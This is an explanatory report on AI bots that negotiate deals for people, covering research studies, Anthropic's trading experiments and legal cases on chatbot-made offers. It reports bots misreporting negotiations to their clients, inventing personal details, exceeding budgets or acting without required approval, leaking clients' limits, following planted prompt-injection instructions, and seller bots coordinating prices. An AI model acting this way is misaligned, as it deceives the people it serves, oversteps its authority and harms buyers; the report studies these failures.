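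Bots that could reply to each other had more mixed results. When they traded two goods, knowing the order of the other side's preferences was often enough to find a good swap. Knowing the exact values helped some models work out how much more they could demand, and their counteroffers raised their own gain but reduced the total. With ten goods there were far more possible swaps, and exact values improved the results for nine of the ten models.

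When the only issue was a price, exact values could make a deal more likely but less even. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, but whichever side spoke first now usually took most of the surplus, which the sides had split fairly evenly before. Seven of the ten models did better with exact values on a measure that accounts for both the deal rate and the evenness of the split. All of these bots had little time to reason, so the same models might do better with more.

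Exact values also made some misleading claims easier to catch. In one trade, a copy of GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", though the offer would have raised that copy's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other copy could calculate this, objected, and got a more even deal.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, which proposed the trade with the largest total gain that both bots would accept. When the mediator had exact values, the results were close to the best possible, even though direct negotiation in the same markets had gone better with vaguer information. This supports the earlier suggestion that both sides could confide in a mediator they trust.

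## How does a bot learn what its client wants when no points are given?

A client who asks a bot for "a cheap flat near work" hasn't said how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter journey. In a laboratory task, the bot's value function would contain the answer. Without that answer, the bot can't tell a good trade from a bad one.

Suppose a letting agent offers a client two flats. Flat A costs $1,200 a month and is 40 minutes from the client's work. Flat B costs $1,400 and is 15 minutes away, so it costs an extra $8 a month for each minute it saves. If the client values each minute saved at $4 a month, flat B leaves her $100 a month worse off than flat A. If she values it at $16, flat B leaves her $200 a month better off. In either case, she could truthfully have asked for a cheap flat near work.

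The bot doesn't know the client's reservation value either, and she may not know it herself until she has seen what else is available. She may also not have told the bot something important. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), bots interviewed employees for less than ten minutes before trading their belongings, and one client ended up with a duplicate of the snowboard he already owned.

### Choosing between two flats

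Researchers call finding out what a client wants "preference elicitation". *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes two standard kinds of question. The bot can ask how much a particular deal is worth to the client (a value question) or which of two deals she prefers (a comparison question). Most people would probably find the comparison question easier to answer.

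One comparison is enough to choose between the flats. If the client would rather have flat B at $1,400 than flat A at $1,200, a minute is worth more than $8 to her. The bot can estimate the figure more closely by changing the rents and asking again. If it starts with a range of $4 to $16, three well-chosen comparisons will narrow that to a range $1.50 wide. But a deal with ten issues, like the car sale in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, could take dozens of questions.

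The bot can also work out whether a question is worth asking. Suppose it treats every figure between $4 and $16 as equally likely. The average is $10, so if it didn't ask, it would choose flat B. That choice has a one in three chance of being wrong, and a wrong choice would cost her $50 a month on average. Asking is therefore worth about $17 a month, or $200 over a year's lease, which easily justifies a minute of her time.

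If the agent cuts the rent of flat B to $1,275, each minute saved costs only $3. Flat B is then the better choice even if a minute is worth just $4 to her, so the bot shouldn't ask her the question.

### The price of a question

Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, turned this idea into a general rule in 2015. Their bot can stop at any point in a negotiation to ask its client what a possible deal is worth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each question has a cost *c*, which represents the bother to the client. For each deal the bot hasn't asked about, it calculates the number *z* that satisfies

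$$\int_{z}^{\infty}(x-z)\,dF(x) = c$$

Here *x* is the bot's expected result from proposing the deal, allowing for the chance that the other side refuses, and *F* is the probability distribution of *x*. The left side is the average amount by which the deal would beat a guaranteed result of *z*, counting any shortfall as zero. If the bot already has a result of exactly *z*, the question is only just worth asking.

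The bot asks about the deal with the highest *z*, if that *z* is higher than the best result it can get from the deals it already knows about. It repeats this after each answer. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that such a rule is optimal for someone deciding which closed boxes to open when opening each one costs something.

In Baarslag and Gerding's example, a bot is buying software for a client named Alice, and the negotiation is nearly over. The supplier has proposed offers 1 and 2. Offer 3 is the bot's own, and the supplier has a 50% chance of accepting it. Going without the software is worth 0.2 to Alice, and each question the bot asks her lowers the value of her outcome by 0.2.

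| Offer | Value to Alice | Average result of choosing it | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.325 |

The bot asks about offer 1 first. It is worth no more than offer 2 on average, but it could turn out to be a much better deal. If Alice values it above 0.325, the bot accepts it. Otherwise the bot asks about offer 3 and then proposes it.

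The bot has to ask questions only because Baarslag and Gerding don't let it propose or accept a deal until it knows what the deal is worth. Under this rule, the best plan gives Alice about 0.35 on average, after a deduction for the questions. If the bot were allowed to guess, it could propose offer 3 immediately and get her an average of 0.525 without asking anything. The rule protects clients from deals that are worse than walking away, but in this example only offer 1 carries that risk.

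Baarslag and Gerding tested their rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. They compared it with asking at random, asking about everything, and asking about the deals that looked best on average. Their rule did best when the penalty for each question was between 0.1 and 0.7. When there was no penalty, it did as well as asking about everything. Once the penalty reached about 0.65, it was best to ask nothing and give up on a deal.

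Baarslag and Gerding's simulated clients could always say exactly what a deal was worth, which real people seldom can. The rule also works with comparisons, if the bot can turn the answers into a number. It assumes that an answer about one deal reveals nothing about the others, although a client who prefers flat B at $1,400 has also told the bot something about every other flat near her work. Baarslag and Gerding acknowledge that asking how much each issue matters can be more efficient.

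ANAC, the competition for negotiating programs, later based a contest on this problem. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, bots in the 2020 league received only a partial ranking of the possible deals and were penalized each time they asked their user for more information.

### A market for books

A language model can learn about its client in conversation, without a fixed list of questions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each then sent a Claude bot to an open trading floor, where it pitched the book, haggled and made deals with other people's bots. The goal was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

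The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the bots' own. The bots put a pair of books in the same order as their clients 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

It is hard to say how much those mistakes would matter to a reader. The percentage counts every pair equally, so confusing her first and second choices lowers it as much as confusing her ninth and tenth, even though the first mistake could lose her the book she most wanted. Her own ranking may also be unreliable, especially if she hasn't read the books. If she would reverse a tenth of the pairs a week later, even a bot that understood her perfectly would match only about 90% of them.

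Anthropic found that the bots traded well. The market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their clients. For example, suppose the best book a client could have got is worth 10 points to her. Her bot wrongly picks a book worth 6 as her favorite, fails to get it, and gets her one worth 5 instead. She loses 4 points because the bot misjudged her taste and 1 because it traded poorly.

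Nearly all laboratory tests give the bots point values for what the client wants. The same bots might do much worse for a client who had only described her wishes in a short chat.

### Tough bots and generous ones

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. The competition at MIT could not have shown this, because every bot there ran on the same model.

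Instructions still made some difference. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), summarised a Financial Times report on the experiment. Bots with instructions to be tough and unsparing did slightly better for their clients. Some of the more cooperative bots deliberately made concessions, such as taking a book lower on their client's list so that every bot could bring one home. (The article also says that employees gave their bots the ranked list before trading. Anthropic's own summary describes the list as a way to score the bots, which fits better with the 61%, since a bot that had the list could simply have copied it.)

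In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic found that instructing bots to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. So toughness seems to help little, if at all, at least when bots trade for colleagues.

A score based on the client's ranking counts a generous concession as a loss. But some clients would gladly take their third choice so that a colleague didn't end up with nothing, while others would be annoyed if the bot gave their book away without asking. How much a client cares about the other side is also a preference, and a chat about favourite novels may not reveal it.

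The participants worked for the company that made the bots, and they had only a second-hand book at stake. A client with less experience of language models might describe her wishes less clearly, and if she were renting a flat, any resulting mistake would last for the whole lease.

### How much to ask

Project Swap suggests that five more minutes of conversation might help a client more than a better negotiator would. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It probably isn't for a free book, since the client could use those minutes to look through the books herself, but for the flat, a single question was worth $200.

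Clients with several bots may have little time for any of them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and human attention had become the bottleneck. A bot that asks its client many questions, even good ones, may therefore be a nuisance if the client's other bots do the same.

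A bot can question its client before the negotiation or during it. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* notes that some negotiations, such as rapid energy trades between households, move too fast for people to take part, so the bot has to ask everything in advance, including about deals that will never come up. When there is time, asking during the negotiation is more efficient, because the bot needs to ask only about deals the other side might accept. But the client has to be available, and a flat may go to someone else while the bot waits for her reply.

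A bot can ask fewer questions if it starts from what other clients wanted. Baarslag and Gerding's bot can take its first estimates from earlier negotiations or from the average person. Such estimates are least accurate for people with unusual needs. If most tenants value a short journey, the bot might pay extra for flat B for a tenant who works from home four days a week. To correct the bot's assumption, she would have to know about it.

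Anthropic is still considering how often a bot should check with its client during a negotiation, according to a person familiar with its work. 凤凰网 attributes this to the Financial Times report.

### What the other side could find out

The more a bot knows about its client, the more it can give away. Suppose she tells it that she would pay up to $1,500 for flat B. If the letting agent finds out, he has no reason to accept $1,400, and she could pay an extra $1,200 over the year. That is six times what the bot gained by asking her to compare the flats. (The bots in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery negotiations failed to exploit such a limit, but a client would be unwise to count on a letting agent doing the same.)

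A bot may reveal such a limit by mistake, as GPT-3.5 did with its secret scores in Abdelnabi and colleagues' six-party game. The other side can also try to trick it into revealing private information. 凤凰网 describes a bot in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiations that tried this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message for the other model to follow. After Project Deal, Anthropic also warned that people might manipulate bots into revealing things they shouldn't.

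As a precaution, a bot can ask its client only for what it needs. Comparing the flats settled which one to pursue without revealing the most she would pay for either. Developers can also keep her limit in ordinary code that returns only whether a proposed rent is acceptable. The language model then can't repeat the figure in a message, though it could work it out by testing one rent after another. The agent might also guess the limit from when her offers stop rising.

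The company that runs the bot may store her limit as well. This is a particular concern when one company supplies bots to both sides, as Meta does for shoppers and businesses. The shopper has to trust that what she tells her bot never reaches the shop's bot. A company could reduce the risk by deleting the client's answers after each deal, but then she would have to answer the same questions the next time she moved.

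## What goes wrong when a bot closes deals on its own?

A client who has to approve each deal can stop her bot from making a bad one. Clients had no such veto in Project Deal, the market in which one employee's bot bought him a duplicate snowboard. Anthropic wanted to find out how well bots could trade for people without supervision. It also secretly tested what happens to people whose bot is weaker than the others.

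### Four versions of one market

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their bots then posted listings on Slack, a workplace messaging service, haggled with each other and closed deals. (Anthropic notes that this is not how it thinks bots should work outside an experiment.)

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every bot ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know which version was real or how the versions differed until they had answered a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market. Its bots made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

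In the mixed markets, employees with Opus made about two more deals each than employees with Haiku. Anthropic compared items that sold in more than one version of the market and estimates that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku sellers, and that Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, the same buyer got the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

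The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, a larger gap, but those averages cover different goods. The $2.45 is therefore a better guide to what a buyer loses by having the weaker bot. Even that may be too high, because Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder. Nobody lost money through having Haiku, since only the deals in the all-Opus market counted.

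### Why the clients didn't notice

In the survey, employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Employees were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was small enough to be chance. They also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, which could also be chance.

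Most clients had too few deals to notice a difference of $2 or $3. Each took part in about five on average in the real market, while Anthropic estimated the price gaps from 782 deals across all four versions. A client who gets $18 for a lamp doesn't know that another bot would have got $20.68. The employees saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, which a real client never would. But those results included different items, and getting the right book may matter more to someone than saving a few dollars. With only 28 people, the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

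The employees were volunteers who traded cheap belongings with colleagues and spent their employer's money, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. The price gaps could be larger between strangers who want to exploit each other, or smaller for goods with a well-known price that a weak bot could look up.

Some of the bots' messages contained invented personal details. One bot offered a free day with its client's dog, and in the long discussion that followed, a bot said it had been slow to reply because "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The two employees and the dog had their day out, so the invention did no harm. But a bot that invented a service history for a used car would be making a false claim in its client's name, and a client who never saw the messages couldn't correct it.

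### How much a weaker bot costs

*The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study, covers larger purchases. Nine models haggled over cars, homes and electronic devices: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers treated R1 as a strong bot and compared how it negotiated against itself with how it negotiated against GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models. The weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than R1 did when buying and got 7% to 14% less when selling.

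The 14% measures the fall in the average price when GPT-3.5 sold to R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit, but profit would fall much more. For example, the study's data include a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost to the seller of $21,596. R1 gave a copy of itself an average discount of 6.1%, which would leave a profit of about $3,750 on the Camry. GPT-3.5 gave R1 a discount of 17.4%, which would leave about $715. The price would be 12% lower and the profit 81% lower.

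These figures may not carry over to everyday shopping. They cover only 39 cases that every pairing completed, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so homes probably account for most of the total. The researchers also had GPT-4o estimate the sellers' costs.

A client can't always solve the problem by choosing a stronger model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* paired models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in simulated supply contracts. Within one company's range, the stronger model did better, as in Project Deal. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, it got 52% of the surplus. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini got 35%. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, got 27% of the surplus when selling to the other two companies' flagships, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. All three are powerful models, and a seller could not have predicted Qwen3-Max's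 poor result from a general ranking of their abilities.

### Going over budget

A bot may also ignore a limit its client has set. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The bot negotiated a discount and agreed to pay $900.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, the researchers gave each buyer's bot one of five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the seller's cost, and told it not to exceed the budget "under any circumstances". With the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides, and the bots should have walked away. These are some of the rates at which models broke their limits:

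| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Clients with little money face a higher risk than the averages show. Bots overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. Across the three budgets that low, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20% of negotiations. Some of the overspending may be a recording error, because GPT-4o read the messages to decide whether the buyer had accepted and at what price.

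Generous budgets caused a different problem. Many bots told the seller their budget, although their instructions discouraged it, and some then paid more than the retail price. Bots with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a bot with a tight budget can only buy at a discount. But bots with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within their budget. A client might therefore do better to give the bot a lower budget than her real one, though she would miss some deals.

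Newer models rarely break a simple price limit. In TERMS-Bench, the test with a simulated opponent, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model broke its limit or another firm rule, such as the allowed range of prices. Seven of the 13 models never broke a rule, and the worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 2.1% of its negotiations.

Newer models do worse when a client's instructions involve more than a price. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models on tasks such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each client gave the bot two limits. The bot could accept any offer better than the first limit without asking, had to ask the client about offers between the two, and could never go beyond the second. In nearly a third of the situations, the client tightened the second limit during the negotiation.

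Depending on the model, bots made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When Liu also counted deals beyond the client's limit and leaks of private information, 48% of agreements broke at least one of these rules. A simple hand-written program got the right result without breaking any rules in 92% of negotiations, compared with 75% for the best model and 6% for the worst. Liu designed the program using knowledge of how the test worked, which gave it an advantage. Liu also ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low and did not test the strongest commercial models, so current products may do better.

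### Deals that lose money

A bot can stay within its budget and still lose its client money, because whether a contract is profitable may depend on a calculation. In the supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. They must agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Their expected profits are

$$\text{buyer} = 60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - T \qquad\qquad \text{seller} = T - 30q$$

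where *D* is how many units customers want. The term in brackets is the number the buyer can sell, which can't exceed either the demand or the stock. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, and the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

The seller's profit is simple to calculate, but the buyer's is easy to overestimate. If average demand is 40 units and the buyer orders 40, it will sometimes run out and sometimes have units left over, so it should expect to sell only about 36, for about $2,160 at $60 each. A bot that multiplies 40 by $60 would expect $2,400. If it then agreed to pay $2,300, it would report a profit of $100 to a client who should expect to lose about $140.

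The bots had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money, but when GPT-4o-mini bargained with itself, 36% of negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side. The rate was 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost zero for the six more capable models. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

GPT-4o-mini was the best of the nine models at staying within budget in *The Automated but Risky Game*. The two results are consistent, because comparing a price with a budget is much easier than estimating how many units a shop will sell. A company that tests a bot only on simple price limits could therefore miss a serious weakness.

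### Deals that take too long

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also compares the bots with an equilibrium, in which both sides play perfectly. If the buyer makes the first offer, the two agree immediately. If the seller goes first, it proposes a contract that a buyer with high demand will accept and a buyer with low demand will refuse. After a refusal, the seller knows that demand is low, and the two agree in the second round. On average, an equilibrium negotiation takes 1.25 rounds.

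The bots took 2.98, partly because sellers usually opened by proposing about 60 units, which was halfway between 40 and 80 and wrong for either kind of buyer.

To measure the cost of delay, the researchers gave each side a patience figure *δ* between 0.4 and 0.9. If the two agreed in round *τ*, each side's profit shrank to

$$\delta^{\,\tau-1} \times \text{profit}$$

A side with a *δ* of 0.7 that agrees in round three keeps 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its profit. Measured this way, the bots lost 34% of the largest possible surplus, compared with less than 4% in equilibrium. Without the penalty for delay, they lost less than 5%.

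The 34% is probably too high for most real contracts, because bots can exchange offers in seconds, and the researchers describe the penalty as a stress test. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer, or if the goods were losing value, as fresh fish does. The extra rounds also had some benefit. The flagship models took 3.25 rounds, against 2.75 for the weakest group, but got 98.9% of the possible surplus before the penalty, compared with 91.0%.

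The patience figures also strongly affected who got the surplus. Buyers got 71% of it when only the seller was impatient, and 40% when only the buyer was. This suggests that a client can lose money by exaggerating how urgently she needs a deal. In the experiment, though, each bot knew the other's figure, whereas a real counterpart would have to guess it.

### When the client stays involved

Involving the client seems likely to prevent many of these mistakes. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* tested this with eight models and seven games, including one about dividing books, hats and balls. In some negotiations, the bot received its client's private information in its instructions and then worked alone. In others, one side's bot had to learn what its client wanted by talking to her, could consult her again at any time, and needed her consent before closing a deal. Another language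 model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the client.

The researchers also tried two less helpful clients. One gave normal guidance at the start and then left everything to the bot. The other said only things like "I'll leave it to you" throughout. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of model, game and kind of client, with these average results:

| Client | Change in her payout | Misconduct towards her | Misconduct towards the counterpart |
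|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | – | 2.6% |
| Always passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Helpful at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Helpful throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The misconduct figures are the share of negotiations in which the bot misbehaved at least once. Helpful clients got better results because their bots made more ambitious opening offers in most games, conceded in smaller steps and held out longer. In the five games where payouts improved, the scores depended on a single number, such as a price, so most of the gain came at the counterpart's expense. In the two games where the sides could trade one kind of item for another, having a client made no clear difference.

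Misconduct includes some honest mistakes. For example, one bot told its counterpart that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200, from $10,800 to $11,000. Misconduct towards the client usually meant misreporting the negotiation. One bot urged its client to accept a price by telling her the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. Another told a passive client that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead, and blamed "the system".

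The correlation between the bots' misconduct and their payout was close to zero. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards counterparts. Misconduct also varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its client in 50% of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average rate with a helpful client would be about 9% instead of 14.3%.

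Much of the misreporting seems to happen when the bot asks the client for approval. In a further test with four of the models, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* found that removing the consent step cut misconduct towards the client from 13.4% of negotiations to 4.3% and hardly changed her payout. Removing the step also takes away her chance to refuse, so this is a poor argument for doing it. But the result suggests that approval offers limited protection if the client has to rely on the bot's own account of the deal.

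Letting the client read the bots' conversation did not make the reports more accurate, and the rate was 13.9%. A careful person might use the conversation to catch a false report, but the experiment included no people. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify misconduct and checked it against one researcher's judgments of 20 negotiations, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Manipulation by the other side

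A counterpart can exploit a bot by pressuring it, misleading it, or planting instructions in messages to it. Liu tested several such tactics, including false deadlines and invented company policies. Planted instructions had the largest effect on average, although another tactic worked better on 9 of the 17 models. Bots followed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included one, depending on the model.

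Some bots revealed their client's limit, in 2% to 80% of negotiations depending on the model. Liu tested the effect with the hand-written program, which normally got 70% of the surplus available to a bot that followed all the rules. When Liu added one sentence revealing the client's limit, the program got none of the surplus, because the simulated counterpart immediately offered the limit and would not change its offer. Liu deliberately made this counterpart harsher than most current bots.

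Ordinary pressure can work on bots too. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that most models earned least against the opponent that bargained hardest and wrote pressuring messages. Those results don't separate the effect of the messages from that of the tougher offers.

Newer models may be better at spotting a source that lies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model chose routes using reports from four other programs, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the model, but it could identify the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of some older models fell to 62%. A bot bargaining with a single counterpart has a harder task, because it may have nothing to compare the counterpart's claims with.

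### One flaw in ten thousand contracts

Human negotiators also overspend and fall for false deadlines. But copies of the same bot tend to make the same mistake, while a company's clerks make different ones.

Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts to negotiate. It can divide them equally among 100 clerks, each with a 1% chance of misunderstanding a rule and getting all their contracts wrong, or give them all to one bot with the same 1% chance. On average, both lead to 100 bad contracts. But with the clerks, there is about a 98% chance of no more than 300 bad contracts. With the bot, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are wrong.

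Real bots are less uniform than this, because each negotiation gives them different information. But Anthropic found that copies of a model often acted alike even when they had many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 bots working on a computer game independently chose the same name for their version of the code. In one run of another experiment, bots sharing a computer system made 2.4 million requests to run their own jobs, and the system accepted only 117.

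Small errors are harder to notice than complete failures. If a bot concedes 1% too much on a $125,000 software contract, the client loses $1,250 and will probably never know. The same error across $500 million of contracts costs $5 million. A counterpart who discovers the weakness can exploit it in every deal with that bot, and other firms can copy the method.

Once a company discovers a flaw in its bot, it can correct every copy at once and search the records for other contracts with the same mistake. Retraining 100 clerks takes longer, and they may not have kept a record of what they said. The total damage from a bot's flaw therefore depends heavily on how soon someone notices it.

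Similar bots may also harm others while serving their own clients well. Anthropic had three to eight bots sell in the same simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the bots could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Sellers would benefit from this because buyers would pay more.

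All of this evidence comes from experiments, most of them simulations. Savings reported by companies that use bots would not reveal such harm, since a bot could save money on average while losing it on one kind of contract. A company could check for it by randomly assigning similar contracts to a bot or an employee, then comparing the resulting prices, cancellations and disputes. To measure the effect of unequal bots, researchers could give some households a stronger bot than others and compare what they paid for the same phone plan.

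Signs of collusion would be harder to interpret, because sellers' prices can also rise together when their costs do. Stronger evidence would be profit margins that rose in markets where several sellers had adopted bots but stayed the same in similar markets where they hadn't.

Software updates could provide another test, because a vendor may change the model behind all its clients' bots on the same day. If those clients then start paying more for the same goods while other buyers' prices stay the same, the update is the likely cause.

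## Who answers for a bot's deal, and how can its authority be limited?

In 2026 a BMW dealer in Toronto offered to buy back a customer's car, then withdrew the offer because a bot had made it. The customer, Zack Giacomelli, had bought the 2021 X3 there in 2023, and it now needed expensive repairs. When he asked about selling it, "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, the amount he still owed on his loan. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, Giacomelli asked for $28,500 to see what would happen. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, and suggested they "lock in today at 3:30".

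A salesperson then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that its offer was a mistake, and that the car was worth about $20,000 to the dealer. After CBC News asked about the case, the dealer agreed to pay the $27,162.79. No court had ordered the dealer to pay, despite the title of Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026), so nobody has ruled on whether the offer was binding.

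### Did the dealer have to buy the car?

A contract usually needs an offer and an acceptance of the same terms, and a bot can write one side's messages. Under Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000, a person and a computer program can form a contract even if nobody at the firm running the program reviews what it does.

Giacomelli's counteroffer is a bigger problem for him. Under the traditional rule, a counteroffer ends the original offer, so he may not have had the $27,162.79 to fall back on, as Jalopnik assumes he did. His claim then depends on Quinn's reply. "Lock in" sounds like an acceptance, but a promise that the team will consider something does not. A lawyer whom CBC consulted thought it was reasonable to believe there was a deal, because Quinn had arranged a meeting, Edelstein reports. If so, the agreed price was presumably the one Giacomelli had asked for, which was more than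 the dealer eventually paid. (That price is itself uncertain, since The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives it as $28,000.)

The dealer's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said that Quinn was only supposed to pass on offers from staff. That is a weak defence, because Giacomelli couldn't have known that. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm that lets an employee appear to have the power to make deals generally can't get out of a deal by pointing to a private instruction. A program isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in the strict sense, but a court could easily reason the same way. Tanya Walker, a Toronto lawyer quoted by Jalopnik, said, "A bot is just like an employee."

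The dealer could also have argued that the offer was a mistake. Shadbolt said an employee's miscommunication led the bot to treat the loan balance as the dealer's price. But a mistake by one side usually cancels a contract only if the other side knew of it or should have known. Quinn's offer was 36% above $20,000, which isn't absurd for a used car, and Giacomelli had no access to the dealer's valuation. Jalopnik contrasts this with a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that a user tricked into agreeing to sell a Tahoe SUV for $1. That user would have found it very hard to convince a court that he thought the offer was genuine.

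### Contracts that nobody read

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted. It allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A person and a program can also form one. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms and whether a party is excused from keeping to them.

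A buyer whose bot pays $900 for a phone when she hoped to spend $500 probably has to pay, since the seller couldn't have known her limit. The Act does let a person cancel a mistake she makes when dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 100 desks instead of 10. The program must have given her no chance to correct the error, and she must report it promptly and not keep the benefit. But the Act has no similar rule for a client whose own bot makes the mistake.

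The UN's commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a program's actions to whoever uses the program to carry them out. Under an optional article, the counterpart can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It may be hard to apply to language models, because they are widely known to make mistakes, and a counterpart could argue that the user should have expected some.

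When both sides use programs, it is also unclear whose knowledge of a mistake counts. Singapore's highest court considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Most of the judges held that Quoine had no right to reverse them. Because the program did only what it was programmed to do, they considered what its programmer knew or believed when he wrote it, and found that he had not been planning to exploit a mistake.

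That reasoning fits a program with fixed rules. With a language model, nobody chooses the prices in advance, but the model's private reasoning may include a remark that the counterpart has obviously misplaced a decimal point. A court might treat that remark as the client's knowledge, even though she never saw it.

The rules on forming contracts are older than language models, so Anthropic went too far on that point when it wrote after Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The law is much less clear about what a bot's maker owes the client. If the maker's terms exclude liability for bad deals, the client may have to bear the loss. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, include software. They cover harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, but not the money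 a client loses by overpaying for a phone.

### When a bot gives wrong information

Several reports on the BMW case cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could pay the full fare and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the airline's website that ruled this out, and Air Canada refused the claim. The tribunal awarded him about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

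The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that a chatbot could be a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this argument, for which the decision is best known, "a remarkable submission". In a passage quoted by The Autopian, it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

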